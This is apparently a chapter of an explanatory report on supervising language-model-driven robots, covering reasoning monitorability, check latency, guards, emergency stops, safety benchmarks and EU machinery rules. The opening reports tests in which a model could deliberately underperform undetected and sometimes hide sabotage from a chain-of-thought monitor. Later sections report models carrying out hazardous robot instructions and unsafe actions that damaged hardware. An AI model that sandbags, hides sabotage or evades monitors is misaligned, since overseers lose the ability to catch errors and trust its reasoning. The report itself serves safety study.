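Written reasoning is also less useful if a model can leave out what matters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately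 do badly on a test without being caught and could sometimes hide sabotage.

Most of these findings come from tests in which Astra was told to evade the monitor, so they show what Astra can conceal but not how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and found it less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

The decline may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it controls what it writes. Better text prediction and some changes in architecture improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on other models' output could increase control over what is written. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through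 their reasoning as they become more capable. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's finding that Astra's successor evades such monitoring better in some tests.

OpenAI's reports are about language models in general, but Astra already operates robot arms, and the same reasoning applies to VLAs. Trinh and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues' argument that if a model can't do a task without written reasoning, the important steps have to appear in the text. But DeepThinkVLA did just as well without any text in Karnik and colleagues' test, so the argument doesn't assure us that its text contains the important steps. A robot can't put candles on a table without moving its arm, though, and a separate reasoner can't make it do so without calling the controller. People can record the movement and the call as evidence, even if the reason for them is never written down.

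### Belief, experience and the candle robot

Moravec thought that a robot able to answer questions about the candles would have "a kind of consciousness", with a simple mental life limited to the things and people around it. This is a much stronger claim than that the robot's explanation is faithful. The case that such a robot has beliefs is also better than the case that it has experiences.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably predicts what it will do. On this view, the candle robot believes that its owner likes candlelit dinners if it puts candles out for dinner but not for breakfast, buys more when they run out, and stops when the owner gets tired of them. A body helps because it gives people many chances to compare the robot's actions with its words. For example, DeepThinkVLA's gripper often closed after the model had written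 "release", so the text is weak evidence that the model intended to let go.

A body provides much weaker grounds for ascribing experience, because everything in Moravec's example could happen without any feeling. "It likes to please its owner" might mean only that one of the robot's conditioning modules sends a positive signal when the owner is pleased. The robot produces the sentence by putting into words part of its simulation's model of itself. Searle's man inside the robot could look up the same part of the model and produce the same sentence without feeling pleased.

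Moravec's defenders can answer that human pleasure may also consist of signals that do a certain job, in which case the robot might have a little of it. But then the pleasure would depend on the signals and the self-model, not the arms and wheels, so a simulated robot that set a simulated table would have an equally good claim to it. Some theories give the body a larger role by tying feeling to the work of keeping a living body fed, warm and undamaged. A robot that recharges its battery does something slightly similar, but on these theories a camera and a pair of arms would not be enough for feeling.

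## How can a reasoning system with a body be supervised?

People can work beside a robot whose reasons they can't verify if something reliably stops it before it does harm. Engineers can check the reasoner's plan, check the commands it sends to the controller, build limits on speed, force and position into the robot, and add a physical stop such as an emergency button. These safeguards differ in how much of the situation they take into account and how soon they take effect.

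### How far a robot gets before a check takes effect

Suppose a robot carries a watering can across a room at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walking pace. A reasoner in a data centre watches through the robot's camera and can order a stop, but network and computing delays add up to 2 seconds. An on-board program with a laser scanner can order the same stop in 20 milliseconds. Before the robot even starts to slow down, it travels

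with the remote check: 1.5 × 2 = 3 m

with the on-board check: 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.03 m, or 3 cm.

Then the robot has to brake. If it loses 3 metres a second of speed every second, it needs half a second and another 0.375 m to stop. A person walking towards it at the same speed closes the gap twice as fast, and covers 0.75 m while it brakes. To avoid a collision, the robot therefore has to detect the person at a distance of at least

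with the remote check: (1.5 + 1.5) × 2 + 0.375 + 0.75 ≈ 7.1 m

with the on-board check: (1.5 + 1.5) × 0.02 + 0.375 + 0.75 ≈ 1.2 m.

Few rooms in a house are 7 metres long. The remote check can still be used to decide whether the robot should set off, but it's too slow to protect a child who runs in from the hall. A low speed limit makes slow checks more useful, because at 0.25 metres a second the robot travels only 50 cm during the 2-second delay.

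### Checking the plan

A person or a second model can review the reasoner's plan, the request and the camera images before the robot moves. This is the only check that can easily account for an action's purpose. For example, the reviewer can reject a plan to heat a can of compressed air, even if every movement is slow and gentle. The reviewer usually has seconds, and sometimes minutes, to decide. The check fails if the reviewer overlooks the hazard or if the robot then does something different from the plan.

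Current models often overlook hazards or ignore them. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave six language models control of a pair of physical arms, along with a tool for giving up and stating a reason. Each model received four unsafe instructions, 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused more than half the time when told to stab a baby doll. But no model refused any of the other three instructions more than once, and these included putting compressed air on a burner and a screwdriver into a toaster.

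Some of these failures may have happened because the model didn't recognise the object. One instruction called a lithium power bank a "black brick", and a model that took it for a brick had no reason to keep it out of water. A screwdriver and a toaster are much easier to recognise, so recognition can't be the whole problem. The models seem to react to apparent violence against a person far more than to the risk of fire or electric shock.

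Earlier tests found the same weakness. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that the most cautious of eight systems in the SafeAgentBench benchmark rejected only 10% of openly hazardous tasks. In another benchmark, many systems could detect a hazard but failed to plan around it.

A second model helps most if its mistakes differ from the planner's. If the planner misses 10% of hazards and a checker with unrelated errors also misses 10%, both miss the same hazard 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the checker is a copy of the planner with the same blind spots, they could both miss close to 10%. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident gets through only where the holes line up.

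### Checking the commands

Software between the reasoner and the controller can inspect each command before the robot carries it out. Leet and colleagues call such programs guards. A guard can change a command, or reject it and end the attempt. One common guard reduces any value that exceeds the hardware's limits, such as a gripper width greater than the gripper can open. Another limits how far the robot may move in a single action.

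Guards are needed in practice. Leet and colleagues cite another team's tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which the model carried out several unsafe actions that damaged hardware and eventually halted the evaluations.

A guard that only compares numbers can work in milliseconds, but it has no information about a command's purpose. The command that moves a can onto a burner may look the same as one that moves a saucepan there. Small movements also add up, since ten permitted moves of 5 cm can take the hand half a metre. Changing a command can also create a new hazard. If the reasoner orders the arm up 30 cm to clear a vase and the guard allows only 10 cm, the next sideways movement may hit the vase. The guard therefore has to report the change, and the reasoner has to look again before it continues.

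### Limits on board

On-board limits apply to what the robot is actually doing. Sensors measure its speed, the force at its joints and the distance to nearby objects, and a simple program slows or stops it when a reading passes a threshold. The program reacts in milliseconds, keeps working if the network fails, and works the same way whether the command came from a person, a language model or a faulty controller.

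Such a limit can still be wrong for the situation. Suppose a robot may press with a force of 50 newtons. If an open palm with an area of 5 cm² touches somebody, the pressure is

50 / 5 = 10 newtons per cm².

If the robot holds a knife whose tip has an area of 1 mm², or 0.01 cm², the pressure is

50 / 0.01 = 5,000 newtons per cm².

The force sensor gives the same reading in both cases, so a reasoner has to identify the knife and lower the limit. Sensors can also fail or miss things. For instance, a scanner that sweeps only along the floor won't detect an outstretched arm.

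### When a stop is dangerous

An emergency button works without a model of the world, but somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button in time. Anthropic's researchers reached it in time when the robot dog headed for a glass door, but were too late when it walked into a bin. Researchers were watching the robot in these tests, so the results don't show how often robots cause harm in ordinary use.

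Removing power is usually the safest response for an arm with brakes, but not for a robot that balances. ISO, the international standards body, is drafting a standard for robots with "actively controlled stability", which it defines as robots that could become unstable without power. The danger can be considerable. A 60 kg robot walking at 1.5 metres a second has a kinetic energy of

½ × 60 × 1.5² ≈ 68 joules.

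If it collapses and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases

60 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 471 joules,

about seven times as much. Cutting the power to prevent a gentle bump could therefore drop the robot on the person. A better emergency stop makes the robot halt, crouch or sit down, and only then removes the power. But that stop depends on working motors and balance software, so it is no use if one of those is the fault. Keeping people out of falling distance is then the only protection left.

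Cutting the network connection is also risky, because a robot told to walk forwards will keep walking if its on-board controller keeps following the last command. Engineers can program the controller to slow the robot down when no new command has arrived for a fifth of a second, but the robot will have moved 30 cm by then. Standing still isn't always safe either, for example if the robot is blocking a fire exit or holding a pan over a flame.

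### How developers test physical safety

ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tests whether models notice physical danger. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, based it partly on accident reports from American hospitals. It has three parts:

- In 319 written scenarios, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, the model identifies the likely injury and judges whether a proposed action would help.
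- In 287 generated videos, it also has to find the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury.
- In 164 images, it has to follow a rule about the robot's body. For example, a robot that can't lift more than 20 kg has to point to the objects it may pick up.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. The best models scored only 74% when judging the effect of an action. With video, accuracy at identifying risks fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and by 40% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the right moment to intervene in 56% of the videos, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers 75 cm in that time.

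The models did worst on the rules about the robot's body, breaking them in 38.6% to 75% of cases. These images were deliberately hard, and each contained at least one object that broke the rule, so the rate would probably be lower in an ordinary kitchen. On the written scenarios, the models may have done better than they would in real situations, which are often ambiguous, because Jindal and colleagues removed scenarios on which human raters disagreed.

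The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But it will probably remain hard to make a check both accurate and fast. Small models, the kind that fit on a robot, generally scored lower than large ones, and all the models improved when they had more time to reason.

Google DeepMind reports progress with its 2026 models but gives few figures. In July, Hansen and Xu (2026) wrote in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume when the area is clear. They don't say how many attempts this involved. In a separate test of finding key moments in videos, such as when to stop pouring coffee, ER 2 was off by 0.96 seconds on average, which is too large an error for preventing a collision at walking speed.

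The company also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a reasoner that directs a controller. According to Parada, it measures whether the reasoner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Checking a plan requires these decisions, so the test is closer to real use than questions about pictures.

The model cards report only limited testing. Google DeepMind tracked the on-board model's collision rates, quality of movement and behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but the model's card gives no results for them. The tests mainly involved stationary robots with two arms, and the card does not cover the risks of walking or driving robots. The ER 2 card reports significant gains in following safety instructions and monitoring people, but it also tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including any setting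 where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury. Read literally, this restriction covers much of what a humanoid would do near people.

These positions are compatible if the reasoner only adds to other protection. For an earlier version, Google DeepMind says that stopping when people approach is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Engineers give a safety rating to a system when they have good evidence that it very rarely fails, and benchmarks of this size can't supply such evidence. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n. A perfect score on all 287 videos would therefore show only that the rate is below

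3 / 287 ≈ 1%.

A robot that meets a hundred people a day could still fail to stop for one of them.

### Testing the model together with its controller

Berman and colleagues warn that a language model's failure to make a humanoid stand up doesn't show that it poses little physical risk, because a deployed model would probably have a ready-made controller for walking or grasping. They conclude that tests of a model alone understate what it can do with a competent controller, so an assessment has to cover which controllers the model will have access to.

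The camera view affected performance, as did the compass and the pointer. Replacing the robot dog's forward view with a camera that followed from behind raised Mythos Preview's navigation score by 10.7 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6, so one model's result doesn't predict how another will respond to the same equipment. Giving a language model access to a controller can also make performance worse. Language models overrode good movements from MolmoAct, for example, so a test of the controller alone can overstate how well the pair will perform.

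An assessment should therefore name the controller, the cameras and other sensors, the tools and the limits, and developers should repeat it whenever one of these changes. This need not take long. Leet and colleagues set up each of their two small benchmarks with a first model in under two days, and each further model took 3 to 8 hours. It would be sensible to start with fixed robot arms controlled by language models in laboratories or light manufacturing, which Berman and colleagues already consider a plausible use.

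### When an update adds a reasoner

Repeated testing matters more if connected robots can gain a reasoner through a software update, as Isola expects. He presumes users would give permission, but notes that the connection could be vulnerable to hacks. More generally, people can defeat any of the safeguards described here.

The owner of a factory arm that stacks boxes assessed the risks of that one movement and placed the fence accordingly. After an update connects the arm to a language model in the cloud, it can respond to any request, including one to pick up a drill, and the old assessment no longer covers what the arm can do. The model can also change later without any further update to the arm. If thousands of arms use the same model, a new mistake can appear in all of them on the same day.

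On-board limits are the obvious protection, provided an update can't change them. The owner could also start with a short list of permitted commands and add to it only after testing. A permission screen is much weaker protection, because someone who agrees to connect a robot to a language model can hardly predict what the robot will attempt.

### Rules and standards

The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 covers many of these robots. It applies from 20 January 2027, which IBF Solutions lists as a correction of the original date, 14 January. Until then, the older Machinery Directive remains in force.

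The EU's Machinery Regulation provides for a human supervisor for autonomous mobile machines. According to *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by the European farm machinery association CEMA, the machine has to send the supervisor information and alerts. The supervisor can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. For a two-legged robot, the safe position matters most, since simply stopping might make it fall.

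Mondaq's *New Machinery Regulation* (2023) explains that a "safety component" can now be software. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* adds that an outside organization must assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A network that only waters plants wouldn't normally count as a safety component. One that the manufacturer relies on to stop the robot near people probably would, although it is less clear whether a network that no longer learns after sale is "self-evolving". Under the regulation, someone who later changes a machine by digital means can take on the manufacturer's duties if the manufacturer didn't plan the change and it creates a danger that requires new protective measures. An update that adds a reasoner could meet this test.

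The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would also have applied its full rules for high-risk systems to AI safety components in machinery. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, changed this. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

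| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | the Omnibus takes most AI Act duties for machinery out of that act |
| 20 January 2027 | the Machinery Regulation |
| by 2 August 2028 | AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in other products, such as toys and medical devices |

The last date comes from Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Different rules may therefore apply to a toy robot or a surgical robot than to a factory robot with the same software.

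Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that the change removes strict duties from the systems that protect workers from serious injury. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* implies that the duties have only moved, which spares manufacturers a second assessment. The law requires protection consistent with the AI Act, so EUROGIP seems right about the intention. But the actual protection depends on requirements that the Commission still has to write, and the Machinery Regulation may apply without them for about 18 months after January 2027. The Omnibus text on EUR-Lex also lets member states allow real-world tests of such systems, under safeguards that each state must set out beforehand.

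Technical standards, which are voluntary, fill in the detail, and following a recognised one helps a manufacturer show that it meets EU law. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. In June 2026, ISO was still reviewing a committee draft of ISO 25785-1, the standard for humanoids and other balancing robots. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests completion in mid-2028.

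ISO 25785-1, the standard written specifically for balancing robots, will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover humanoids in homes. Service robots in homes and shops come under ISO 13482, whose new edition was awaiting final approval in June 2026. A humanoid in a home has to balance and will come into contact with untrained users, and Prather argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook both issues.

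### Supervising separate and merged designs

A design with a separate reasoner and controller gives supervisors more ways to monitor and control the robot. They can read the plan, block a call such as "pick up the knife", and keep a record of every request. They can also replace a poor checker without retraining the controller. A single network like RT-2 has no call between reasoner and controller for them to block. Merging therefore removes some of the protection, but it leaves the fastest protections, on-board limits and physical stops, which work equally well with both designs.

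Separating the reasoner from the controller can also cause accidents. The instruction "Put the pan down" omits the fact that the pan is full of hot oil, and a reasoner that misjudges when a step is finished may make the hand let go too early. A single network might avoid such errors because it wouldn't have to reduce the information about the oil to a short sentence. But no published comparison shows that merged robots have fewer accidents, and NVIDIA's separate reasoner made GR00T 2 more successful at assembly.

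The frames that DreamZero predicts could partly replace a written plan. But when it runs fast enough to be usable, those frames are still mostly noise, and a checker might not recognise a knife in them. Generating clear frames would bring back much of the delay that running at this speed avoids.

A fair comparison would give both designs the same robot, tasks and on-board limits, then count dangerous movements as well as successes. It should include instructions that should be refused, because otherwise a controller that carries out every instruction perfectly would get the best score.
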